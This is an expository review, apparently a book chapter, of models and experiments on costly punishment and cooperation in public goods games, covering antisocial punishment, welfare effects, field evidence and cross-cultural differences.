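Punishers can recover their losses if their targets respond by cooperating. The lone punisher who lost 7 tokens among three defectors is 27 tokens worse off than someone in a group where everybody defects. But if the three defectors contribute from the next round on, everyone in the group earns 32 tokens per round instead of 20. The punisher gains 12 tokens per round and makes up the loss within three rounds. The former defectors still finish ahead of the punisher, but while punishers are rare, most defectors are in groups without one, so punishers can do better than the average defector.

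Costly punishment is less likely to evolve in large groups, where a punisher has more defectors to deal with and other punishers may punish the same ones. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that the difficulty comes largely from an unrealistic assumption, that a punisher must punish every defector every time. In their simulations, agents' probability of punishing could evolve, and agents cooperated whenever someone who had punished them before was in their group. Some simulations reshuffled the groups after every round, so punishers kept meeting agents they had not yet punished.

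In one simulation run with groups of five, the probability of punishing a defector evolved to about 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the other four members would punish was then 59 per cent, and people cooperated about 90 per cent of the time even when no one who had punished them was present. In groups of 20, a probability of about 10 per cent supported a cooperation rate of at least 90 per cent when the gains were large. Punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff by 1 and the target's by only 0.9, so punishers could not gain an advantage simply by hurting their rivals. When Krasnow and colleagues erased people's memory of who had punished them, punishment almost disappeared.

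The large groups had an important advantage, though. Each contribution of 1 gave every member a fixed benefit, so the total benefit grew with the size of the group. In the groups of 20, each member got 0.8, for a total of 16, and the contributor lost only 0.2 overall. In the four-player game, a contributed token produces only 1.6 tokens in total, and the giver loses 0.6. Krasnow and colleagues found much less punishment when cooperation brought small benefits and people met only briefly. They also assumed that being punished once made someone cooperate whenever that punisher was present.

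Krasnow and colleagues therefore reject the view that punishment can evolve only through genetic or cultural group selection. Individual selection may be enough when punishers often meet their targets again and those targets readily change their behaviour. If people punish strangers they will never meet again, the benefits go to others, and something else has to offset the punishers' losses. The two kinds of explanation can also work together. In the model of coordinated punishment, punishers gain individually in groups that just reach the threshold, but they need some kinship between group members to get started.

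### What if defectors can punish too?

The main versions of all these models don't let players punish contributors for contributing, but some people do so in experiments. This antisocial punishment, directed at someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, can undo the effect of punishing defectors. If one player takes 15 tokens from each defector and another takes 15 from each contributor, withholding again saves 12 tokens, as it would without punishment.

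David Rand and colleagues showed in 2010 that antisocial punishment can stop cooperators from invading defectors in populations where people interact with their neighbours. In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) then added antisocial punishment to the game in which people can opt out. It evolved, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. Contributors normally replace people who opt out, but those who opt out can prevent this by punishing contributors.

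The objection also applies to group selection. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) reports that earlier models supporting punishment in such populations allowed only defectors to be punished. When models also include antisocial punishment, punishment is much less effective at promoting cooperation in these populations.

Frequent experimentation with new strategies doesn't solve the problem either. It helps if only contributors can punish, because it keeps introducing players who punish defectors. But *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) found that if every kind of punishment is possible, experimentation introduces just as many players who punish contributors. When players nearly always choose strategies at random, the two effects cancel exactly, and cooperation does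 no better than it would without punishment. In simulations with 100 players, selection did not favour cooperation at lower rates of experimentation either.

The exact cancellation depends on people being equally likely to try either kind of punishment. People who experiment may well be more inclined to punish defectors, but a model that assumes this inclination cannot explain where it came from.

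Punishing cooperators may even help in one special case. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* argues that conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation by punishing people who cooperate unconditionally. This punishment could limit the number of unconditional cooperators, who let defectors back into a population of reciprocators.

García and Traulsen (2019) offer a more general answer in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. They extended the model of the enforcement fund to include funds that punish contributors. These antisocial funds reduced cooperation when players could not see which funds existed, but cooperation became stable once players could see the funds and adjust their behaviour. This held even with all 65 possible strategies in the simulation and when nobody could opt out.

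The population settled into a mixture of two types. Supporters pay 0.7 into a fund that punishes defectors and always earn 1.3. Opportunists pay nothing into the fund and contribute to the joint project only if the fund exists. They earn 2 if at least one of the other four members of their group is a supporter, and 0 otherwise. If opportunists make up a share x of the population, the two types earn the same when

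2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3.

The population is then 77 per cent opportunists and 23 per cent supporters, so 73 per cent of groups have a fund. A defector who sets up an antisocial fund in this population earns at most 0.8, so antisocial punishment cannot spread.

García and Traulsen assume the funds work as intended, without corruption. Their simulations also used a low mutation rate, so they do not show what would happen under the constant experimentation that Hauser and colleagues studied.

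*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) returns to peer punishment and combines it with two kinds of reciprocity. In the model, strangers play the donation game and everyone knows everyone else's reputation. A player who follows the combined strategy helps anyone after receiving help in the previous round. Otherwise, the player helps people with a good reputation and punishes those with a bad one. Only people who follow all these rules keep a good reputation.

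With the payoffs of the running example and no punishment, the population can settle at half reciprocators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 0.75. If reciprocators give up 1 to reduce the payoff of a person with a bad reputation by 3, the share of reciprocators rises to 79 per cent and the average payoff to about 1.37, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. But punishment has to be efficient. If the punisher and the target each lose 0.5, reciprocators still make up only half of the population, and the average payoff falls to about 0.63.

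The remaining defectors protect the reciprocators from second-order free riders. Unconditional cooperators who help defectors lose their good reputation, and reciprocators then treat them like defectors, even though they still give up some of their own payoff to help others. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators would keep their good reputation and could spread by drift. Antisocial punishers cannot invade the mixture of reciprocators and defectors either. The mixture can also survive when the reciprocators' strategy takes a little extra effort to follow. Under the same condition, reciprocators who use only reputation and punishment lose out to unconditional cooperators.

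These results hold for very large populations in which everyone agrees on reputations and nobody makes mistakes. Private opinions and misjudgements can ruin reputation systems, and Sasaki and Uchida have not yet tested their strategy under either condition. The strategy also cannot spread when it is rare. With the more efficient punishment, reciprocators must make up at least 21 per cent of the population at the start, or defectors take over.

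## Does punishment leave groups better off?

Punishment can raise contributions and still make a group poorer, because the punisher and the target both lose money. In the four-player public goods game, each contributed token brings the group a net gain of 0.6 tokens. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, spending five tokens to punish a defector costs the group 20. If the defector responds by contributing everything, the group gains 12 tokens per round and more than recovers the cost by the second round. If the defector doesn't change or takes revenge, the group may never recover it.

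### Do people contribute more when others can punish them?

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of the four-player game with punishment and ten without. "Partners" stayed in one group throughout, while "strangers" joined a new random group every round. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then give each of them up to ten punishment points. Every point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, three cost four and ten cost 30, so punishing was much cheaper when several people shared the task. If three full contributors each gave a lone defector one point, the defector's earnings fell from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 the defector would have earned by contributing.

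Contributions rose sharply in both kinds of group:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Cooperation usually breaks down when players know which round is the last. It held up here because players could still punish each other after the final contributions. A player who cared only about money would not have punished anyone at that point, since there was nothing left to gain, but people evidently expected to be punished anyway. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of partners contributed all their tokens, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

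Players received more punishment the further their contribution fell below the average of the others. Punished partners who had contributed less than 20 tokens raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens. Krasnow and colleagues' model of individual selection relies on targets responding to punishment in this way, but it assumes a complete change of behaviour rather than a few extra tokens.

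When a stranger responded to punishment by contributing more, the benefit almost always went to people other than the punisher. Strangers had a small chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a longer working paper of the same title, also report sessions in which no two people met twice. Contributions in these sessions did not differ significantly from those of ordinary strangers, and people punished low contributors even in the last round. They repeated this design with 240 students in a 2002 study. Each token spent on punishment now took three from the target, and more than 80 per cent of participants punished someone at least once in six rounds. Fehr and Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" because the punisher pays for a benefit that goes to others.

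Fehr and Gächter think people punish out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18. Their median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale, but only 4 when the others had contributed between 3 and 7 francs. When the students imagined being the low contributor in the generous group, they expected even more anger from the others, with a median of 7. Because the encounters were imaginary, the answers show that people expect defection to cause anger, but not that anger caused the punishment in the experiment.

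### Do the gains outweigh the costs?

In the first round of the Zurich experiment, groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more in the last round. Strangers earned more with it only in the last two rounds, ending about 10 per cent ahead. The early losses came from heavy punishment, and the later gains came partly because contributions collapsed in the games without it. Whether punishment left groups better off therefore depended on how long the game lasted.

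In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found only one in which punishment had raised average earnings. Punishment had lowered average earnings in several others, including the 2002 study. The researchers suspected that it would do no better in repeated two-person games, where players can already respond to defection by defecting.

In one experiment, 104 students in the Boston area played a repeated game in pairs. After each round, the same two players had a 75 per cent chance of playing another round together. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others. Defecting gained 1 unit and took 1 from the other player. In half of the sessions, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

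When players could punish, cooperation rose from 43 to 60 per cent of moves with the larger benefit and from 21 to 52 per cent with the smaller one. Average earnings did not change significantly in either case. Players who punished more earned less, and in the sessions with the smaller benefit the five highest earners never punished anyone. High earners tended to answer defection with defection, much as tit for tat does, while low earners tended to answer it with punishment, so the high earners' success was not simply luck in avoiding defectors.

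The payoffs help explain this. Against someone who defects again, a player who also defects earns 0, while one who punishes loses 2 units. Punishment also often led to more defection or punishment in return. Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other purposes, such as dominating weaker people. But their result applies most directly to pairs, because in larger groups tit for tat is a poor substitute for punishment.

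Retaliation is a problem in groups too. Players in the Zurich experiment never learned who had punished them, so they could not take targeted revenge. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) describes an experiment with an added stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments met with retaliation, and cooperators became less willing to punish defectors. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those in a game without punishment, even though most people in that game defected.

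Short experiments may also miss the benefits of punishment. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, with groups of three. Punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer games. The losses from punishment came mostly at the start, and afterwards the threat of it kept contributions high with little actual punishment. Boyd and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because in their model punishers lose very little once nearly everyone cooperates.

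But this result depends on players knowing who contributed and being unable to take revenge, and a long game helps only if the punishment eventually stops. In other 50-round games, the public record sometimes wrongly listed a contributor as a defector. Punishment of ordinary strength then lowered earnings even in the long run. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran 30-round games and found that punishment raised earnings when nobody could retaliate. When players could punish anyone at any time, including in revenge, groups did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment.

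### Do people choose groups that allow sanctions?

In most experiments, the researchers decide whether players can punish, but in a 2006 study Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide. Before each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the first group could pay to punish or reward others.

About a third of participants chose the group with sanctions at first. The high contributors among them punished low contributors heavily, and contributions rose. In the group without sanctions, contributions fell towards zero and people began to leave. By the end, more than 90 per cent of participants had joined the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed almost everything. Many newcomers had contributed little in their old group, but they began to contribute, and often to punish, soon after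 they moved.

A 2023 replication in seven laboratories succeeded by every criterion in five of them. The finding seems fairly robust, but it doesn't show that punishment alone would attract people, because the group with sanctions also allowed rewards. Free movement also gave sanctions an advantage, because the people who introduced them had chosen to join and later arrivals could see how well the group was doing.

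People may prefer to leave punishment to someone else. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, volunteers played one game in which they punished defectors themselves and another in which they paid in advance into a fund that punished defectors for them. Some groups then played a game in which both systems were available. When cooperators who didn't support punishment had to pay the same fine as defectors, most people chose the fund, although it cost them money even when nobody defected. This result matches Sigmund and colleagues' model of an enforcement fund.

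Fear of revenge is another reason to hand punishment over to an organization. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that punishing offenders is dangerous because they often resist, and that people therefore willingly give the state their right to punish.

### When does punishment help?

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why they disagree. Fehr and Gächter used groups of four for ten rounds, while Dreber and colleagues used pairs for an average of just over three, with a different kind of punishment and different payoffs. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, addressed this by varying 14 features of the game at once. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants, who made 147,618 decisions.

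The features included most of those that earlier researchers had varied one at a time. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds. In some games, players could chat, see each other's earnings or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment removed one to four tokens from the target. Every combination of the other features was played with and without punishment, so any systematic difference between the two versions came from punishment.

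The experiment had two waves. The first covered 320 versions, nearly all of them played by only one group, so that the researchers could look for patterns across a wide range of games. The second covered 40 new versions, each played by 8 to 12 groups, and tested whether those patterns held elsewhere. To compare earnings across games, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. They call this normalized efficiency. In a preprint, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) give these averages:

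| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment therefore raised contributions but lowered earnings on average. On the scale of the four-player game, the first-wave increase in contributions would add about 0.8 tokens per person per round. But an efficiency of 0.63 corresponds to earnings of about 27.6 tokens, whereas people who contributed 80 per cent without punishment would earn 29.6. The losses from punishment would therefore be about 2 tokens, more than twice the gain. This conversion is rough because some of the games also allowed rewards. The evidence for higher contributions is strong in both waves. The loss in efficiency was smaller in the second wave, and the data were just compatible with no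 average loss.

The effect of punishment varied widely between games. In the first wave, efficiency with punishment rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one set of similar games, a gain of 43 per cent, and fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in another, a loss of 44 per cent. Alsobay and colleagues grouped the versions into 20 clusters to make these estimates, because most had been played only once. The second wave is more reliable because it repeated each version. Its effects ranged from a gain of 29 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent.

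Even these figures probably overstate the true range, because the largest and smallest of 20 estimates are probably due partly to luck. Alsobay and colleagues attribute only about 37 per cent of the variation in the second wave to real differences between games. Still, tests in both waves indicated that chance alone could not explain the variation.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave. It predicted how much groups would earn with punishment, based on the rules of the game and what groups earned without it. They then used it to predict the results of the second wave, and checked how much worse the predictions became when they randomly shuffled one feature at a time:

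| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can communicate | 60% | Positive |
| Tokens start in the common project | 18% | Depends on whether players can contribute part of their tokens |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Positive only if players can communicate |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Positive |

Communication mattered over three times as much as any other feature. Players who can talk may agree on what everyone should contribute, decide together whom to punish and avoid arbitrary or excessive punishment. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. Communication seems to help even when players can retaliate against those who punished them. In other experiments that allowed this, players whose identities stayed fixed contributed and earned more if they could talk.

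Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate, and this effect was smaller if they could also see each other's earnings. This limits how far the result of the 50-round experiment applies. In that experiment, groups of three eventually gained from punishment without talking, but across a wide range of games lasting up to 30 rounds, extra time alone did not make punishment more effective. Both results may be right, since small groups that play for 50 rounds have more opportunity to settle into cooperation.

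The effect of where the tokens started was harder to explain. When they began in the common project, punishment worked better if players could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Surprisingly, knowing how much a target lost for each token spent on punishment hardly improved the predictions, even though this ratio can determine whether punishment spreads in evolutionary models. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the social setting may matter more than the strength of the punishment, but they also warn that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first wave.

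The model explained 53 per cent of the variation in the second wave. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 experts and 500 laypeople for predictions. The experts' average prediction explained 2 per cent and the laypeople's 5 per cent, and none of them individually did better than the model. However, most of the experts were social scientists from a general forecasting platform, and only six were included because they had published on public goods games. With only 20 results to predict, the model's advantage over the experts' average was of borderline statistical significance.

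The participants, recruited through the online platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, contributed 73 per cent of their tokens even without punishment, compared with 38 per cent among partners in Zurich. Punishment has less to add when people already contribute so much, which may partly explain why it did so badly on average. The experiment also provides little evidence about places where people respond to punishment differently, including those where they often punish cooperators. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of a large gap between these games and real problems such as vaccination or recycling, and advises policymakers to run experiments of this kind in the settings they care about.

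### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that punishment experiments show many people will pay to punish defectors if an experimenter gives them an easy way to do it. But he found little evidence for another conclusion researchers had drawn from the experiments, that such punishment sustains cooperation in everyday life. In the ethnographic record of small societies without a central authority, people usually deal with offenders through gossip, ridicule and exclusion. When they use force, they tend to agree on it first, so that no individual has to bear the burden or the risk of revenge alone.

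Communities that manage shared land or water appoint guards and set fines, and rarely rely on unpaid individuals to punish others. In some villages in the Italian Alps, anyone who caught a neighbour overusing the common land could keep part of the fine, so punishing could be profitable.

One of Fehr and Gächter's own examples fits Guala's account. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike-breakers, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. This could hurt the strike-breakers badly, but each neighbour gave up little by taking part. Their other example is closer to the experiments: when petrol was scarce in the United States in 1979, motorists got into fistfights with strangers who jumped the queue, and one driver was shot dead.

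Gächter replied that costly punishment should be rare where it works, because people who expect it will avoid provoking it. The 50-round games show that this is possible. But punishment could also be rare because there is no threat of it, so researchers have staged violations to see how people respond.

In the main underground station in Athens, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors drop litter or block the side of the escalator that people use for walking. Most passengers did not confront the actors, but some did, even though they were unlikely to meet them again. People were much less likely to object to littering than to blocking the escalator, even though the rule against littering was better known. In a later experiment at a German railway station, which they ran with Rockenbach, strangers also punished litterers indirectly by refusing to help them. When people had the opportunity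 to withhold help, they confronted the litterer less often. In both studies, fear of retaliation seems to have discouraged people from speaking up.

These studies show that some people punish strangers at some risk to themselves, but not that the punishment makes the strangers behave better. Evidence from Ethiopia connects enforcement more closely to results. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups that managed forests there. They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if they expect enough others to. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and these members spent more time patrolling to keep out people who took wood illegally. But the researchers did not assign people to groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

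Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that punishment helps the Turkana, herders in East Africa, sustain cooperation in war. A cattle raid may involve several hundred men, many of whom don't know each other, and each is tempted to stay out of danger and still claim a share of the animals. The Turkana have no central authority to stop this. If the community judges that a man deserted or acted like a coward, men of his own age may tie him up and beat him, or make him pay a fine in livestock. This is strong evidence that people can enforce cooperation without a state, but the Turkana discuss the case first and punish as a group, whereas players in most laboratory games have to decide alone.

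## Why are cooperators punished in some societies?

Most early experiments on punishment took place in Western Europe and the United States, where players mainly punished people who contributed little. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game in 16 cities around the world. They found that in some cities, antisocial punishment (of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher) was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

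The 1,120 participants were all undergraduates of similar age and mostly middle-class background, which made the cities easier to compare. They played in fixed, anonymous groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. When punishment was allowed, each player could spend up to ten tokens punishing each of the other three, and every token spent took three from the target, who never learned who had spent it.

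### How much did the cities differ?

The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens, and which eight cities had the most antisocial punishment:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Among the eight most antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | No |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | No |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | No |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | No |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | No |
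| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | No |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | No |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | No |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | Yes |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | Yes |
| Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro) | 10.6 | 10.9 | Yes |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | Yes |

Contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city without punishment, but held steady or rose in all of them with it. The levels with punishment varied widely, and students in Boston contributed about three times as much as students in Athens. A city's contributions without punishment poorly predicted its contributions with it. Melbourne had the lowest average without punishment and gained 9.2 tokens with it, while Dnipropetrovsk had one of the highest and gained 0.3. Punishment made no statistically significant difference in five cities.

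Players in all 16 cities punished low contributors to a similar extent, and the differences between cities were only borderline significant. Antisocial punishment varied far more, and the cities with the most of it had the lowest contributions. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

The same pattern appeared among groups within a city. Among groups that started at the same level, those whose average antisocial punishment was one point higher contributed about 1.3 tokens less in later rounds. Antisocial punishment may not have caused all of this difference, because doing badly may also lead a group to more of it. In cities with more antisocial punishment, students contributed less even in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had used it. They may have come to the laboratory expecting less from strangers.

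### Were the targets really cooperators?

Whether punishment counts as antisocial depends only on how much the punisher and the target each contributed. If one player contributes nothing and punishes another who also contributes nothing, the punishment counts as antisocial, even though the target is a free rider.

The alternative is to compare the target's contribution with the group average. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, pointed to misdirected punishment as one reason punishment often brings groups little or no net gain. Punishment is "perverse" if the target contributed at least the group average. Suppose four players contribute 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, an average of 12.5. If the first player punishes the second, the punishment is antisocial but not perverse. If the fourth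 punishes the third, it is perverse but not antisocial.

Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, reanalysed the data from the 16 cities with this second definition and found similar results overall. Cities where a large share of punishment was antisocial also had a large share of perverse punishment (rank correlation 0.93), and contributions were lower where either share was high.

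Fu and Putterman also found that people's responses to punishment differed between cities. Their analysis adjusted for each player's position in the group, because low contributors tend to move towards the group average anyway. In the eight less antisocial cities, each token others spent punishing a below-average contributor was associated with an increase of about 0.9 tokens in that person's next contribution. In the eight more antisocial cities, the increase was only about 0.3, and punishing people who had contributed the average or more made them contribute less.

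Herrmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak response to punishment. People have less incentive to contribute more if they expect to be punished either way, and they may feel less ashamed when others punish them for contributing little. Punishment was also a less clear signal in the more antisocial cities. Fu and Putterman calculate that a below-average contributor who was punished in a highly cooperative city could assume, with about 90 per cent accuracy, that the punisher had contributed more. In less cooperative cities, the accuracy was only about 75 per cent.

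Still, players who contributed more were usually punished less. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, used the same data but looked at how much each target had contributed, without comparing it to anyone else's contribution. In most cities, each additional token contributed reduced punishment by between 0.05 and 0.1 tokens. Riyadh and Muscat were the only cities with no clear relationship. Andrews also found that people who contributed nothing often punished others who contributed nothing, and that in many cities contributors were no more likely than defectors to punish anyone. Some of what counts as antisocial punishment is therefore free riders punishing other free riders.

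### Why would anyone punish a cooperator?

Thöni (2013) wrote in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* that no experiment had yet systematically separated the possible motives for punishing cooperators. Most of the evidence comes from checking whether the observed punishment fits the pattern each motive would produce.

The most obvious explanation is revenge. Low contributors who are punished may suspect the high contributors and punish them in return. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across all 16 cities, players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. But *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) reports that this link was statistically significant in only two of the eight most antisocial cities, Samara and Seoul, compared with five of the other eight. Revenge therefore seems to occur, but it does not explain why some cities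 have so much more antisocial punishment than others.

The same paper reports an experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in one group, while others never met the same person twice and so could not take revenge on whoever had punished them. Players spent about as much on punishing cooperators in both versions, and those who had just been punished did not spend more. The comparison is not very precise, because the version with changing groups had only five independent sessions. Players may also punish high contributors because they expect high contributors to punish them, and a test based on past punishment would miss this.

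Another possible motive is rivalry. Spending one token to remove three puts the punisher two tokens further ahead of the target. Someone who cares about earning more than others therefore has a reason to punish anybody, including people who contributed the same amount.

A dislike of inequality can also lead people to punish cooperators. Suppose a group has three full contributors and one defector, and two of the contributors hate falling behind. Before any punishment, the contributors have 24 tokens each and the defector has 44. If those two each spend 4 tokens on punishing the defector, they and the defector end up with 20, but the third contributor still has 24. By spending one more token each, they can bring everyone down to 19. They punish the third contributor for being a second-order free rider, someone who contributes but doesn't help punish defectors.

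Thöni tested this explanation on data from three studies. If it were right, the highest earner in a group would never punish, and players would punish a cooperator only if they also punished someone richer. Most antisocial punishment did not fit these conditions. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, even the highest earners punished others. This is easier to explain by rivalry than by a wish for equality, but it could also come from revenge or mistakes.

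Some people may resent generous contributors for making them look bad, or suspect them of having a hidden motive. The evidence is mixed. Andrews found that players who contributed 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than those who contributed 10 to 19. But in most cities, antisocial punishers punished higher contributors less severely, the opposite of what we would expect if they resented generosity. Some may have punished people who matched their own contribution to push them to give more.

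Other punishers may want everyone to behave alike. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorts players by whom they punished over the whole game. In Boston, 45 per cent punished only people who had contributed less than they had, and 10 per cent punished both these people and those who had contributed as much or more. In Athens, the figures were 10 and 55 per cent. In most cities, very few people punished only cooperators. The paper calls those who punished both groups "norm-keepers" and suggests that they enforce a norm of mediocrity. Several other motives would also fit their behaviour. The classification also depends on who is in a player's group, since someone grouped with full contributors has no low contributor to punish.

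Finally, people may treat the other players as outsiders. The players in these experiments were strangers to one another, and people in collectivist societies, where much of life takes place within close-knit networks, may be quicker to see strangers as members of another group. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries that score higher on a standard measure of collectivism. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* similarly proposes that people are less likely to punish cooperators whom they consider part of their own group, and that social and economic conditions affect whom they include in it.

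No one has shown that this explains the differences between cities. *Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues) reviewed 28 studies that compared punishment across societies and found mixed and fragmented evidence on its social and cultural sources. For example, studies of whether collectivism makes people more willing to punish have conflicting results, partly because they measure different kinds of punishment.

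### Do people outside universities punish generosity?

Students are a small and unusual part of any population. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) studied 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, farmers in Papua New Guinea and wage workers in Ghana. Instead of the public goods game, it used two games about sharing a sum equal to a day's local wage.

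In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so the second player can give up their own share to punish the first. In the third-party punishment game, the first player decides how much to give the second, and an observer can then pay a tenth of a day's wage to take away three times as much from the first player.

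People in every population punished more often as offers became less equal, but their willingness to punish varied widely. In five populations, fewer than 15 per cent of people rejected an offer of a tenth of the money, while in four others more than 60 per cent did. When the first player gave nothing, about 28 per cent of observers among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania paid to punish, compared with more than 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Differences in age, sex, education, income and wealth explained only a small part of this variation.

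In the 16 cities, by contrast, students differed little in how heavily they punished free riders. The games are too different to compare directly, but the small differences in the cities may partly reflect how similar students are.

Some people also rejected very generous offers. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject an offer as it rose from half the money towards all of it. In two of them, about half or more rejected an offer of everything. Rivalry can't explain this, because accepting would have left them with all the money and the other player with none. Suspicion of excessive generosity is a more plausible explanation, and it could also contribute to antisocial punishment.

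Populations that punished unequal sharing more also gave more to strangers in a separate game without punishment. This fits theories in which punishment and generosity evolved together through genes and culture, but a correlation across 14 populations cannot show which came first.

### Does punishment work better where people trust each other?

Punishment may raise contributions most where trust is low, because people who trust each other contribute anyway. Or it may work best where trust is high, because people there see punishment as a fair reminder of what the group expects, and feel guilty rather than angry.

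Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, compared these predictions by pooling 83 results from 18 countries, with 7,361 participants. They measured the effect of punishment on contributions in standard deviations, and trust by how people in each country answered when asked whether most people can be trusted. Punishment raised contributions more in countries with higher trust. Trust alone explained 11 per cent of the variation in results, and the relationship remained after they accounted for national wealth, democracy and differences in how the experiments were run.

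The figures for individual countries show how loose the relationship is:

| Country | Trust score | Effect of punishment on contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 166 | 1.12 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 1.04 |
| Saudi Arabia | 107 | −0.15 |
| China | 97 | 1.23 |
| South Korea | 75 | 1.64 |
| United States | 59 | 0.81 |
| Russia | 57 | 0.03 |
| Greece | 52 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | 9 | 0.33 |

Saudi Arabia has a higher trust score than the United States, but punishment did not help there. Russia and the United States have almost the same score and very different results. Part of the difference comes from the experiments, since six of the seven Russian results are from one-round games, in which players could not respond to punishment. The effect in the ten-round game in Samara was 0.39.

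The meta-analysis is also not fully independent of the 16-city study, which supplied 15 of its 83 results and the only results for ten of its 18 countries. Both studies could therefore be wrong in the same way if, for example, the students in Athens or Riyadh were unusual for their country. Balliet and Van Lange also found signs that experiments in which punishment had no effect were less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect across all countries from 0.77 to 0.57.

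Even if the relationship is real, its direction is unclear. Trust may lead people to see punishment as well meant, but people may also learn to trust strangers by living where others reliably enforce good behaviour. Balliet and Van Lange think both happen and reinforce each other.

### Can informal punishment replace courts?

Herrmann and colleagues found that informal punishment was less valuable where the rule of law was weak. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as many scholars have argued, people enforce rules themselves where courts and police are weak. They compared punishment in each city with two national measures. The first was the strength of civic norms, measured by how strongly people in surveys condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers crime and the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement.

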